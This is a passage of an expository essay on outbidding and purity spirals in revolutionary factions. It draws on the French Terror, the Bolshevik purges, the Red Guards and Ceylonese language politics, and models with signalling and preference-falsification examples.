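# Outbidding and purity spirals inside revolutionary factions

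## What outbidding and purity spirals are

Outbidding is competition in which each rival takes a more extreme position than the others to appear more committed to a cause. Political scientists study it mostly among parties that compete for votes. Historians have also used the idea to explain why some revolutionary movements turned on their own members, but they disagree about how much of the violence it accounts for.

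An episode in Paris in March 1794 shows the pattern on a small scale. On 4 March members of the Cordeliers Club, a radical political society, hung a black veil over the board that displayed the Rights of Man. Jacques Hébert, editor of the popular newspaper *Père Duchesne*, attacked Amar, a member of one of the committees that governed France, for hesitating to try sixty-one Girondins, deputies from a group that had already lost power. Parisians did not rise in support of the club, and on the night of 13 March the government arrested Hébert and several of his allies. A police observer attended the club the next day. His notes, published by the Center for History and New Media as *Police Report on a Session of the Cordeliers*, show that members were still looking for conspirators to denounce and that their target was now Hébert.

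Hébert had made readiness to try the Girondins a measure of loyalty, and Amar fell short of it. When such a contest takes place inside one group, it can become a purity spiral, which keeps escalating because each new extreme becomes the minimum expected of a loyal member. The spiral depends on its audience, meaning whoever judges the members and hands out trust, office or safety. The audience may be a crowd, a superior, a leader or the other members. It cannot see commitment directly, so it judges by words and acts.

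### Where the terms come from

The French word for outbidding is *surenchère*, a bid that tops another bid at an auction. The historian Patrice Gueniffey made it central to his account of the Terror, the period of emergency government and political executions in 1793 and 1794. In *La politique de la Terreur* (Gueniffey 2000), he argues that competition among revolutionaries, not the resistance they met, drove the Revolution to extremes. The English text of his later article, *A History of Violence in the French Revolution* (Gueniffey 2018), translates the word as "overbid" and "outbidding".

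That article also quotes an earlier description, which Adrien Lezay-Marnésia published in 1797. Lezay wrote that persecuting the other side was the best way to become popular, so each politician had to outdo his rival in violence. The loser then came under suspicion of complicity with the enemy, and to clear himself he demanded more severity than the winner had.

French writers also use the word more loosely. An article in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire blames the power vacuum that opened in 1790 on "surenchères politiciennes", which seems to mean little more than politicians' one-upmanship.

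In political science, the idea developed through the study of ethnic parties. Rabushka and Shepsle (1972), in *Politics in Plural Societies*, traced it in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where about seventy percent of the population was Sinhalese and most of the rest Tamil. In the early 1950s every major party endorsed *swabhasha*, the use of local languages instead of English in government. The slogan was vague enough that a Sinhalese voter could take it to mean Sinhalese alone and a Tamil voter could take it to mean both languages. By the 1956 election the demand had become Sinhalese only. The governing United National Party (UNP) adopted that position after its opponents did, and said the change would take two to three years. Its challenger, S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike, promised it within forty-eight hours. His coalition won fifty-one seats and the UNP kept eight.

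Rabushka and Shepsle explain the result by treating a vague slogan as a lottery, since voters do not know which policy will follow from it. Where one community forms an overwhelming majority, a candidate who promises that community's favoured policy outright can beat one who offers a vague slogan. In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), Donald Horowitz argued more broadly that a party that draws its votes from one ethnic group has little to gain from appealing to other groups and a great deal to lose to a more extreme rival within its own. Zuber, in *Is Federalism Conducive to Ethnic Outbidding?*, similarly defines ethnic outbidding as electoral competition in which the parties of ethnic groups adopt "ever more radical positions" on ethnic issues.

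The escalation is not automatic. Political scientist Kanchan Chandra argued in *Perspectives on Politics* that institutions that restrict ethnic politics to a single dimension destabilise democracy, while those that let several dimensions of identity compete can sustain it. When rivals compete on only one dimension, they can distinguish themselves only by taking a more extreme position.

The British journalist Gavin Haynes popularized the term "purity spiral" in January 2020, with an essay for UnHerd and a BBC radio documentary about quarrels over racism among knitters on Instagram and authors of young adult fiction. The sociologists Campbell and Manning (2018) had already recorded the phrase in *The Rise of Victimhood Culture* as a name for infighting among activists, but Haynes added a definition. In his account, a purity spiral begins when a community fixes on a single value that has no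 upper limit and no single agreed interpretation. Without an upper limit, nobody can be devoted enough to be safe, and without an agreed interpretation, nobody can appeal to a rule against a stricter rival.

Haynes compared his knitters with Robespierre and the Red Guards, and the comparison has spread further than the evidence supports. Writers mostly use "purity spiral" as a reproach. In *Should you be Afraid of your Inner Puritan?*, Redfern and Whatmore (2020) begin with a complaint about "the intolerance of ideological mobs" on the contemporary left, then apply the term to the English Puritans and to the French Revolution, which they call perhaps the greatest purity spiral in history. A shorter version ran in The Conversation as *History tells us that ideological purity spirals rarely end well*. Used this broadly, the term covers almost any revolutionary severity. The philosopher Condorcet,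 for instance, was already a fugitive when he was caught, because the Convention had ordered his arrest months earlier, after he attacked its new constitution. Redfern and Whatmore write that he was arrested for something as simple as carrying a copy of Horace. The term is still useful for the narrow process in which a standard rises because members compete to meet it, as long as writers don't assume in advance that the process took place.

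### Rivals before a public, rivals inside a faction

The Ceylonese parties competed for voters. A party that was outbid lost seats, but it survived and could campaign on another issue, so the bidding could stop for a while when voters cared more about something else. In 1965 the UNP campaigned on economic mismanagement and the government's alleged dictatorial practices. Language did not dominate that election. The UNP came first with 66 of 151 seats, and a Tamil entered the cabinet for the first time since 1956. The defeated side then returned to communal themes, and by 1970 ethnicity was prominent again.

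A member of a revolutionary faction has fewer ways out. He cannot easily change the subject when his own loyalty is in question, and leaving counts as evidence against him. The essay *Red Leviathan* suggests that the stakes are so high because a revolutionary government that has given up constitutional legitimacy bases its authority on fulfilling the revolution, and therefore on the power to define "revolution". A colleague who disagrees is then hard to tell from a counter-revolutionary. Such a system has no room for a loyal opposition, and leaders settle their differences by purge, the removal of members judged disloyal by expulsion, arrest or death.

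The deputy François Chabot was in this position in November 1793. According to the Archives parlementaires, the printed proceedings of the French assemblies, he told his fellow deputies that he had never meant to form an opposition party that would delay the revolutionary laws, and that he had only wanted discussion. He thanked the Jacobins for keeping watch over the generals and the deputies, and swore to be a Jacobin until death.

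In practice the two kinds of rivalry overlap. Bandaranaike's coalition had planned to allow some "reasonable use of Tamil" after its victory in 1956, but dropped the plan under pressure from extremists in its own ranks, who were not running against it. Hébert spoke to the members of his club and to the Paris crowd at the same time. Which audience an actor feared still matters in each case, because a politician who loses an election faces a different penalty from an official who loses his superior's trust.

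### Four possible causes of harshness

Revolutionaries can make harsh demands for reasons other than outbidding. Hébert may have sincerely believed in what he demanded. Revolutionaries also act harshly in response to real threats from enemies or on orders from someone with authority. These explanations lead to different expectations about timing, who goes furthest, and what would count as contrary evidence.

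| Cause | When harshness should rise | Who should be harshest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbidding | After a rival raises the demand, or when a member falls under suspicion | Members whose standing is insecure | Demands that stay the same when the rivals or the audience change |
| Sincere conviction | When believers gain the power to act | People who have long held the same view | Private letters or diaries that express doubt |
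| Real danger | When armies, revolts or plots come close | People nearest the threat | Harshness that grows after the threat recedes |
| Orders from above | After a directive arrives | Whoever received the directive, to much the same degree | Subordinates who go beyond it unprompted |

Historians of France have long argued over several of these causes. The review essay *Actualité de la Terreur* describes two schools that dominated the twentieth century. One, Marxist or close to it, attributed the Terror to circumstances, above all foreign and civil war. The other attributed it to politics and held that terror was part of the revolutionary process from 1789. The books under review explain the Terror through emotions instead, though fear or anger could accompany any of the four causes. The subtitle of Gueniffey's *La Terreur* (2003) lists exceptional circumstances, ideology and revolutionary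 dynamic, which roughly correspond to danger, conviction and outbidding. Ideology matches conviction only loosely, because a doctrine can shape what people say in public whether or not they believe it.

Evidence from the 1956 election can only partly separate the causes. The UNP took up Sinhalese-only after its rivals had, as we would expect from outbidding. Once in office, Bandaranaike signed a pact that recognised Tamil as the language of a national minority and permitted its use for administration in the north and east. Uncompromising Sinhalese denounced it at once. His willingness to sign suggests that he made the forty-eight-hour promise partly to please his audience. But politicians with real convictions also compromise, so a reversal like this is only weak evidence.

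Shifts toward radicalism are just as hard to interpret. Hébert's newspaper was fairly moderate until early 1791 and turned radical after that. He may have changed his mind or noticed what sold, and the shift alone isn't enough to tell which. Private papers are of limited help. People who fear denunciation seldom write down their doubts, so a diary without any proves little, although a diary full of them is strong evidence against conviction.

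Danger is the explanation for harshness that is hardest to separate from outbidding, because the two tend to occur together. An invasion gives people a reason to be harsh, but it also makes their audience more suspicious, so they gain more by looking loyal. The best evidence comes from comparisons where only one of them varies, such as two provinces equally near the front where the officials of one have much more to fear from their superiors. Orders can also be hard to distinguish from outbidding. A leader who rewards officials for exceeding a target has in effect ordered them to compete, and in that case the sign of outbidding is that officials asked for a higher target than the one they received.

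Timing can also rule out an explanation. The French assembly kept purging itself long after the Jacobins fell, and more than a hundred of its deputies were arrested in new waves (Harder 2015, *Elle n'a même pas épargné ses membres !*). Jacobin ideology therefore cannot be the main cause of the purges. This doesn't show that outbidding caused them, because revenge or fear of the Jacobins' return would have produced arrests in the same months.

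### The three cases

The Jacobin Club began as a society of deputies in 1789 and grew into a national network. Its leading members sat in the National Convention, the assembly that governed France from September 1792. For the period before June 1793, New World Encyclopedia's *National Convention* counts 302 deputies in the Mountain, the radical group closest to the club, 178 Girondins and 153 in the uncommitted Plain, with several dozen more whose allegiance is disputed. An insurrection in Paris between 31 May and 2 June 1793 drove out the leading Girondins. The government executed Hébert and his allies in March 1794, and in April it executed Georges Danton and his allies, who had wanted to relax the Terror. Maximilien Robespierre, the best-known member of the governing Committee of Public Safety, was overthrown on 27 July 1794. The Paris crowds, the Convention, the Revolutionary Tribunal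 and the club all judged loyalty. In late 1793 the club examined its members in a *scrutin épuratoire*, or purifying ballot. According to the introduction to the *Œuvres politiques de Fabre d'Églantine*, the deputy Fabre had to explain at this ballot how he had suddenly become rich.

The Bolsheviks, a wing of the Russian Social Democratic party since 1903, seized power in late 1917. In 1921 they banned organised factions within the party and carried out a general purge of its members. After Lenin died in 1924, Joseph Stalin defeated first Leon Trotsky and the Left Opposition, then an alliance of Trotsky, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, and finally the Right around Nikolai Bukharin. An assassin killed Sergei Kirov, the party's head in Leningrad, in December 1934. Three public trials of former leaders followed in Moscow between August 1936 and March 1938, and the mass arrests of the Great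 Terror ran from the summer of 1937 to November 1938. Party meetings, control commissions and superiors judged members' loyalty, with Stalin at the top of the hierarchy. The NKVD, the political police, investigated and made the arrests.

**The Red Guards, 1966–1968.** Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966, and students in Beijing formed the first Red Guard groups that month. Party work teams judged the students' loyalty in the first weeks, until Mao withdrew them. After that the groups judged one another and appealed to Mao, to the Central Cultural Revolution Group that spoke in his name and, from early 1967, to the army. Children of party officials led many of the early groups, but "rebel" groups began challenging them in the autumn of 1966. In 1967 the rebels at the capital's universities split into two alliances, Heaven and Earth. Mao began to end the movement in July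 1968 by sending teams of workers and soldiers onto the campuses, and that winter the authorities began moving students to the countryside in large numbers.

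## Why a harsh demand proves loyalty, and why the demands rise

A revolutionary faction has to judge its members' commitment without being able to see it, and far more powerful rulers have the same difficulty. Wintrobe (2012), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, notes that even with force and vast sums of money, a dictator cannot know whether his people's support is genuine. Threats may make it harder to know, because frightened people hide their discontent. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, re-examine this last claim, that repression leaves a ruler less secure because he learns less about what people think.

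Economists' general answer to problems of this kind is signalling. In a column carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2021), the economist Paul Krugman wrote that people sometimes do costly and seemingly pointless things to prove that they have some attribute. A costly signal convinces an audience because sending it is harder on an uncommitted person than on a committed one. If a harsh speech is equally hard on the believer and the doubter, either both will make it or neither will, and the audience learns nothing.

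### A worked example

Suppose that a faction's trust is worth 10 to each member, in posts, influence and safety. To earn it, a member must publicly demand a measure of severity *s*, where higher numbers mean harsher measures. Making the demand places a burden of *s* on a committed member and 2*s* on a doubter, who thinks the measure is wrong and has to act as if he didn't. Each member makes the demand if the trust is worth more to him than the burden. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning works for any numbers that give the doubter the greater burden.

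The table shows what each member gains or loses at four levels of severity, first when trust is worth 10 and then when it is worth 20.

| Severity | Trust worth 10: committed member | Trust worth 10: doubter | Trust worth 20: committed member | Trust worth 20: doubter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6 | +2 | +16 | +12 |
| 6 | +4 | −2 | +14 | +8 |
| 9 | +1 | −8 | +11 | +2 |
| 11 | −1 | −12 | +9 | −2 |

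When trust is worth 10, any demand between 5 and 10 separates committed members from doubters. Doubters will also meet a demand below 5, and even committed members will refuse one above 10. A committed member has no reason to go much beyond 5, because meeting a demand of 6 proves his loyalty as well as meeting a demand of 9 and is easier.

Now suppose that fear doubles the value of trust to 20. A purge, or even the rumour of one, can do this because the trust that used to bring a member a post now also keeps him out of prison. The lowest demand that separates committed members from doubters also doubles, from 5 to 10. A demand of 6 no longer proves loyalty, because a doubter now gains 8 by making it. Committed members who want to stand apart have to demand more than 10, even though nobody in the faction has become crueller or more convinced.

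This gives a single rise, but in a purity spiral each rise causes the next. That can happen if harsh measures frighten the members who have to endorse them. Suppose the value of trust starts at 10, each point of severity adds one point to it, and the standard is always half the value of trust. A standard of 5 then raises the value of trust to 15, which requires a standard of 7.5, which raises the value of trust to 17.5. The steps get smaller and the standard settles at 10. If each point of severity adds two points instead, the standard climbs from 5 to 10 to 15 and never settles. Whether demands level off or keep rising therefore depends on how much fear each new measure creates. A historian who sees demands rise two or three times in a row cannot tell from this alone whether they were going to level off.

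Scarcity also raises the demands. When a faction has more committed members than posts, doing what a doubter would not is no longer enough to win one. The committed must outbid one another, and if a post is worth 10 to them, each can sacrifice up to 10 before it stops being worthwhile.

### When someone else bears the harm

A harsh demand can prove something about the revolutionary who makes it only if he also loses something by making it. A student who earns a difficult degree to impress employers does the studying himself, but when a revolutionary calls for an arrest, most of the harm falls on the person arrested.

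One burden of making a harsh demand is guilt. Calling for an arrest weighs more on a doubter, who may believe that the victim is innocent or the punishment too harsh, than on a committed member, who believes neither. This burden best fits the worked example, but an audience can't observe it and some people hardly feel it.

A member who denounces moderates loses his friends among them and has nowhere to go if he later changes his mind. That is a much greater loss for someone half thinking of leaving than for someone who expects to stay for life. The political scientist Xavier Marquez applies the same reasoning to praise in his 2020 blog post *Unscrupulous Flattery*. Where extravagant praise of a leader damages a person's reputation everywhere else, it shows that he has tied his fate to the leader's. Marquez thought this was true of Donald Trump's associates at the time.

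Shared guilt binds members in a similar way. An official who has signed an order for executions cannot easily join a side that wants to put the signatories on trial. His colleagues can therefore rely on him even if they suspect he never believed in the order. In that case, they have made him dependent on them but learned very little about his convictions.

The risk of later revenge depends on who the victim is. Hébert's demand for a trial of the fallen Girondins was fairly safe, since almost any member of his club could have said the same. His attack on Amar, who was still in office, was much riskier.

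When the victims are weak and despised, all of these burdens can be very small. Suppose they fall to a tenth of what they were, so that a demand imposes a burden of 0.1*s* on a committed member and 0.2*s* on a doubter, with trust still worth 10. Doubters will now join in any demand below 50, and only demands between 50 and 100 separate them from the committed. The faction has to do ten times as much harm to learn the same thing about its members. If the burden falls to zero for everyone, no demand separates them, however severe. Members can then match each new demand without any burden to themselves that would end the contest.

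A harsh demand may even benefit the person who makes it. Roman senators under the early emperors could gain by persuading the emperor that their colleagues were plotting against him. Lezay-Marnésia saw the same incentive in the French Revolution. Under those conditions, an opportunist has as much reason to be harsh as a believer, so harshness is poor evidence of belief.

Audiences often take harshness as evidence of loyalty. In *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* (2015), Marquez argues that a dictator cannot learn much from people who merely keep quiet, so he wants them to act, typically by denouncing others who fail to praise him. Krugman, quoted in the blog post *The Real Inflation Crisis* (2021), likewise asks how a leader could recognise loyalty in people unwilling to harm others and their own reputations. Yet some of the people who denounce others privately share the doubts they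 punish, which sociologists call false enforcement.

### Who passes the test

The worked example leaves out people who can lie without discomfort. *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma* (Crabtree, Kern and Siegel, 2020) presents a formal model in which they matter a good deal. The model deals with dictators and subordinates who show loyalty by praising the leader extravagantly, so it applies to revolutionary factions only by analogy. People who praise a leader they do not admire are engaging in preference falsification, meaning that they publicly express a view they do not hold, and most people dislike doing it. Praising the leader is easier for loyal people, who already believe something close to the praise, and for unscrupulous people, who don't mind lying.

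Theorists call this a screening model, in which someone who lacks information about people sets a test that leads them to sort themselves. The dictator observes how far each subordinate takes part in the cult and assigns jobs accordingly. Unscrupulous people can be useful to him. As Marquez explains in *Unscrupulous Flattery*, a dictatorship's repressive agencies need people who will torture, kill and confiscate without much hesitation, and a man willing to repeat barefaced lies is likely to be good at other dubious work. Loyal people with more scruples may suit propaganda or supervision better. Crabtree and colleagues show that the cult improves the dictator's appointments under a wide range of circumstances. The improvement is greatest when the traits that make praise easy are also the traits he wants in the job.

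A revolutionary faction looking for sincere believers must also worry about opportunists. The worked example can be extended to include one who believes in little and bears only half the burden *s* of a demand. With trust worth 10, he will make any demand below 20. A demand of 6 keeps out the honest doubter but lets in the opportunist along with the committed member. Raising the standard to expose hypocrites can leave the faction with mostly hypocrites, because above 10 the committed member drops out and only the opportunist remains.

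Crabtree and colleagues also give a reason why displays escalate even when nobody has become more afraid. Acts that were once extreme become normal, so the dictator has to offer his subordinates more extreme ones. In the worked example, if habit makes each demand half as hard to bear, the lowest demand that separates doubters from the committed rises from 5 to 10, with trust still worth 10. The dictator must also avoid believing his own propaganda, because a leader who enjoys the praise for its own sake will find it harder to tell who is merely unscrupulous.

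Marquez doubts that the model explains the best-known cults. Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest associates, seems to fit the model. He coined the term "Stalinism", falsified votes in the Central Committee in 1934 to help re-elect Stalin, and survived the purges of the 1930s. But Stalin had watched the leading Bolsheviks for years and did not need their flattery to learn how ruthless they were. Marquez, who says he is no expert on the period, suspects that the cult did more to stop them from uniting against Stalin than to inform him about their loyalty. In China, Lin Biao promoted the cult of Mao in the 1960s and seems to have had no illusions about him in private.

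If Marquez is right, displays of loyalty can spread and persist without proving anything. Each person who joins in makes the others less sure whom they can safely confide in, which protects the leader whether or not he learns who is loyal. Harsh demands inside a faction could work the same way, so even if everybody made them, that is not evidence that anybody thought they revealed who was loyal.

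### How common praise loses its information

Researchers can test whether displays of loyalty carry information if they know from other evidence who belongs to which faction. The political scientist Victor Shih did this for China in *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008). Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's leader until 2002, promoted the Three Represents, a doctrine that the party should represent advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the interests of most of the people. Shih analysed official newspapers from 2000 to 2004 and found that Jiang's protégés were more likely than others to repeat the doctrine. A leader can therefore use an ideological campaign to monitor his followers.

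The result shows that displays followed factional ties, at least for a few years, but not that they escalated. It also leaves open why the protégés joined in, since some may have admired the doctrine or acted on instructions. The pattern did not last. In provincial newspapers from 2005 to 2012, members of Jiang's own faction, the "Shanghai Gang", were less willing to echo either his doctrine or that of his successor, Hu Jintao.

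Displays of loyalty also lose their value when too many people adopt them. Marquez calls this "flattery inflation", a phrase he took from Aloys Winterling's biography of the Roman emperor Caligula and developed in the blog post *Flattery Inflation* (2011). The early emperors controlled the troops in the capital and were richer than any senator, but senators remained their social equals in name and competed with one another for honours. A senator could get ahead by showing special loyalty, for example by informing on a colleague or flattering the emperor.

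Flattery was safer for everyone, but it quickly lost its effect. Prominent Romans received their friends and clients at home each morning, and the number of callers showed how important a man was. No senator could safely stay away from the emperor's house, so hundreds crowded in, all claiming to be his friends. In the senate, any member could propose an extraordinary new honour for the emperor, and the others did not dare to vote against it. Each senator was trying to raise his own rank, but together they lowered the standing of the whole senate. Marquez compares this outcome to a tragedy of the commons, in which people pursuing their own interests ruin something they share.

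Suppose forty of a hundred officials are loyal. While only the loyal ones praise the leader, he can be certain that anyone who praises him is loyal. Once thirty of the sixty doubters copy them, only forty of the seventy officials praising him are loyal, or about 57 percent. When everyone joins in, the share falls to 40 percent, which the leader already knew. Praise no longer helps him identify who is loyal, but nobody can safely stop, because the first official to fall silent would stand out.

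Soviet institutions competed in a similar way in the 1930s by naming themselves after leaders. The historian Malte Rolf studied how towns and institutions took the names of leading Bolsheviks, and Marquez described his findings on the same blog as *Unscrupulous Flattery*. When a lower committee planned a bust of Lenin, the committee above it had to have a bigger one. Eventually almost every institution bore a leader's name, so having one no longer distinguished anybody, but the practice continued because an institution could hardly go without one. Some had motives besides loyalty. One university wanted to name itself after Kaganovich partly to get money for a new dormitory, and a party committee in Voronezh that was in danger from the Terror tried to bring him to a festival in his honour.

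Once ordinary praise has lost its value, rivals have to do something that others will not copy so readily. Marquez (2020), in *The mechanisms of cult production*, argues that people can show loyalty by doing things that sacrifice their dignity or the respect of their peers. Farrell (2025), in *Flattery inflation*, uses this argument to explain why praise becomes absurd. An official loses nothing by offering a sensible compliment, but one who announces that Kim Jong-il has mastered teleportation makes himself ridiculous to everyone except the person he wants to impress. If many courtiers compete for that person's attention, their displays of loyalty keep getting more extreme.

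According to Marquez, the competition typically emerges when everyone knows that publicly recognising the leader's exceptional qualities is rewarded and failing to do so is punished. In the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo paid painters well for flattering portraits, and newspaper columnists who failed to mention his achievements became the targets of anonymous letters, some of which he wrote himself. *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* adds two further conditions: someone has to be committed to enforcement from the beginning, and the required display has to grow in small steps. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, did not manage to start such a competition, partly because he could not reliably monitor what people said about him or punish them for it.

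### Three ways a group's average can rise

A faction can become harsher on average because members change their views, because they feign harsher ones, or because moderates leave. Contemporaries who listened to the speeches would have noticed the same change in each case, but what happens afterwards differs with the cause.

Suppose five members prefer measures with severities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3. If the member at 1 leaves, the average rises to 3.5, and if the member at 2 follows him, it rises to 4, though none of the remaining members has changed his view. The member at 3, who used to be in the middle, is now the mildest, and if the group then expels its mildest member, it will expel him. The outcome of a majority vote would also shift from 3 to 4.

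The average would also have reached 4 if the two mildest members had stayed and moved to 4, whether sincerely or not:

| What happened | Public positions afterwards | Public average | Private average | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two mildest changed their views | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The two mildest feigned | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The two mildest left | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

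Departures can change which faction holds the majority in an assembly, even if no member changes his mind. Not counting deputies whose allegiance is disputed, the Mountain fell just short of a majority in the French Convention, and the removal of thirty Girondins gave it one.

However, departures alone can never push the average in the example above 5, the position of the harshest member at the start. When a faction begins to demand measures that none of its members wanted before, some members must have changed their views or started pretending to, unless harsher people have joined.

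Members can change their views for ordinary reasons, such as new information about an enemy, but they can also influence one another. Discussion tends to make a group more extreme in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. Costly displays, such as ritual mutilation, animal sacrifice and martyrdom, may add to this. Henrich's *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* suggests an evolutionary explanation for them, in which people learn beliefs more readily from someone whose actions would be against his interests if he did not hold those beliefs. A harsh demand could therefore win over listeners as well as prove the speaker's commitment. In Henrich's model, a whole population can settle into costly displays and stay there, but it can equally well settle into having none.

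Feigned support is difficult to detect, but some of the best evidence of it comes from a modern survey of ordinary citizens. *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade* examines why Vladimir Putin's popularity soared after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It combines a survey that questioned the same Russians before and after the surge with a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which ones. Only some of the lists include the sensitive statement, so researchers can estimate how many people agree with it without exposing anyone. About three quarters of the people who rallied to Putin were dissembling to some degree. That figure would include people who merely exaggerated their support, so it does not mean that three quarters secretly opposed him. Answering a survey question is also much easier than calling for a colleague's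 arrest, but the result shows that a large public shift can contain a great deal of pretence.

Historians have no list experiments for 1793 or 1937, but they can follow individuals. In the table, the three members who stayed averaged 4 both before and after the others left, so a historian who tracked them would find no change. The historian would find a change if the mild members had stayed and shifted, but would need private papers, or evidence from after the pressure ended, to tell whether they had converted or were feigning. Later evidence helps because people who only feigned can drop the pretence once it is safe, while converts need a reason to change back. This test is imperfect because former believers have a strong reason to claim later that they were pretending.

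These routes can also reinforce one another. Expelling a mild member makes the faction's average stated view harsher and frightens the mildest members who remain. If they then feign harsher views to avoid being expelled next, the average rises further.

### What stops the rise

Outbidding will slow down if the burden of a demand grows faster than its severity. This is likely when members run out of distant enemies and have to denounce friends and colleagues. Suppose that a demand of severity *s* imposes a burden of *s*²/10 on a committed member and *s*²/5 on a doubter, so that the last steps hurt far more than the first. With trust worth 10, the lowest demand that separates the two is about 7. Doubling the value of trust raises that demand only to 10, an increase of about two fifths, whereas previously the demand doubled too. The runaway case from the worked example, in which each point of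 severity added two points to the value of trust, now settles a little below 14.

As the demands rise, they can harm the leader too. Denunciations in Rome reduced the number of senators available to command the emperor's legions and govern his provinces. They also made real conspiracies more likely, because the more freely senators accused one another, the less a conspirator had to lose. A leader who notices such harm in time has his own reason to stop the escalation.

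In Haynes's account, a purity spiral has no upper limit. If everyone instead accepts a ceiling, agreeing that loyalty requires no more than a demand of 8, nobody gains by asking for 9. With trust worth 20, doubters will meet the ceiling too, so the faction gives up trying to tell them from loyal members and settles for outward conformity. This may be why ceilings are hard to maintain when people fear hidden enemies.

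Limiting one kind of loyalty display can also push the competition into another. The emperor Tiberius detested flattery and banned the senate from declaring certain honours. In *Flattery Inflation*, Marquez compares the ban to price controls and considers it about as ineffective. Senators could still prove their loyalty by informing on one another, and they continued to do so.

An arbiter can end a dispute about loyalty by giving a ruling that the rivals accept. Augustus, the first emperor, did something like this without issuing orders. He lived in a relatively small house, stood for office in the normal way, and let senators know indirectly what he wanted, so they could give it to him without guessing. Tiberius lacked this skill, so senators kept misjudging what he wanted, and each mistake gave somebody else a chance to denounce them. An arbiter therefore has to be clear as well as powerful.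 He also has to want the contest to end. Caligula restrained flattery at first but began to encourage it in the third year of his reign. When senators said he was like a god, he took them at their word and made them worship him. Marquez thinks Caligula meant to humiliate the senate and depend on it less.

A safe exit lowers the stakes of losing the faction's trust. In the worked example, a member without that trust was left with nothing. Suppose he can instead retire to a quiet life worth 6. With trust worth 10, a doubter now gains only 4 by staying, so he will leave rather than make any demand above 2. The lowest demand that separates him from the committed falls from 5 to 2. Other sources of income and protection have the same effect, because they make members less dependent on one audience's opinion. When moderates leave, the faction can become more extreme on average even though its remaining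 members feel less pressure to outbid one another.

Finally, a judge can punish excessive demands. When trust is worth 20, a committed member gains 9 from a demand of 11. A penalty of 10 on every demand above 10 turns that gain into a loss of 1, so the member will keep his demand at 10 or below. The penalty has to rise as fear makes trust more valuable. If the value of trust rises to 30, a demand of 16 still gains a committed member 4 after the penalty. The judge must also be secure enough to impose the penalty. If his own loyalty is in doubt, a rival can call his moderation proof of sympathy with the enemy, and the judge then has the same reason as everyone else to demand more.

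## How members who doubt come to punish other doubters

A harsh measure can survive in a faction even when most members privately dislike it, because each member can judge the others' views only by what they say in public. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used preference falsification to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah fled. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's own aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

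In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs the benefit to his reputation, which grows with the side's number of supporters, against the integrity he loses by saying what he doesn't believe. He ignores which side would govern better because he has too little influence to change the outcome.

Suppose that joining a side is worth 10 times its share of the public, and that complete honesty is worth 4. If people expect the opposition to have 30 percent support, someone who wholly favours it gets 3 + 4 = 7 for saying so and 7 for siding with the government, so he gains nothing by speaking up. At 40 percent, he gains 2 by being honest. A person who leans only slightly towards the opposition, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, keeps quiet until the figure passes 46 percent. A small event that raises expectations can therefore bring a few people into the open, and their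 example brings out others. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied this reasoning to Eastern Europe in 1989, where governments had looked invincible because people hid their dislike of them.

Kuran also suggests why new revolutionary regimes turn on people who risked their lives for the revolution. The leaders remember how quickly their predecessors' support collapsed, so they fear that any opposition they tolerate will soon become unstoppable. This fear would be a motive for purges even without outbidding.

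Preference falsification explains why a doubter speaks in favour of a measure he dislikes, but not why he would attack a colleague for hesitating over it. If more people hesitated, the measure might fail, which is what he privately wants.

### Why a doubter would enforce

Perhaps few members would punish anybody, but nobody knows this. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm and wrongly assume that the others accept it. Prentice and Miller found in 1993 that American college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were. Such a norm is fragile because it depends on a mistake. In Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", a child laughs at the naked emperor and goes unpunished, and the pretence ends.

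The pretence can last much longer in a faction where members really do denounce the first person to laugh. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) explain why doubters might join in. True believers want others to obey for the right reason and despise people who obey only to be accepted, so a doubter who has complied worries about being found out. He probably worries too much, since psychologists have found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. A doubter who pressures someone else looks like a believer. Centola and colleagues take this idea from Kuran's 1995 book on preference falsification.

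They compare this to a witch hunt, in which the accused could save themselves only by naming others. Each accusation frightened more people into proving their own innocence, and the hunt could continue even if nobody in the village believed in witches.

Historians and sociologists can seldom tell who is pretending to believe, so Centola and colleagues used a computer simulation. They placed 1,000 simulated people, or agents, on a grid, with eight neighbours each. Believers privately support a norm and doubters privately oppose it, each with a level of conviction *S* between 0 and 1. Believers have a conviction of 1 and always comply with the norm. Doubters' convictions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38.

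Agents respond to net pressure, which is the number of neighbours enforcing the norm minus the number pressing people to break it, all divided by the total number of neighbours. Enforcing carries an extra burden, *K*, set at 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. *W* is the share of an agent's neighbours acting against that agent's belief.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| A doubter complies | Net pressure is greater than *S* |
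| A doubter who complies also enforces | Net pressure is greater than *S* + *K* |
| An agent acting on his own belief presses others to follow it | *S* × *W* is greater than *K* |

In the last two rows, a strong conviction makes a believer more willing to enforce the norm and a doubter less willing. A believer stops enforcing it once his neighbours comply, because he has what he wanted, but a doubter feels more pressure to enforce it when more of his neighbours are enforcing it.

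### One neighbourhood worked by hand

For example, three believers might form a column on the grid, surrounded by doubters. At the start everyone acts on his own belief and nobody enforces anything. Six of the middle believer's eight neighbours are breaking the norm, so *S* × *W* is 1 × 0.75, well above 0.125, and he begins to enforce it. The believers above and below him do the same.

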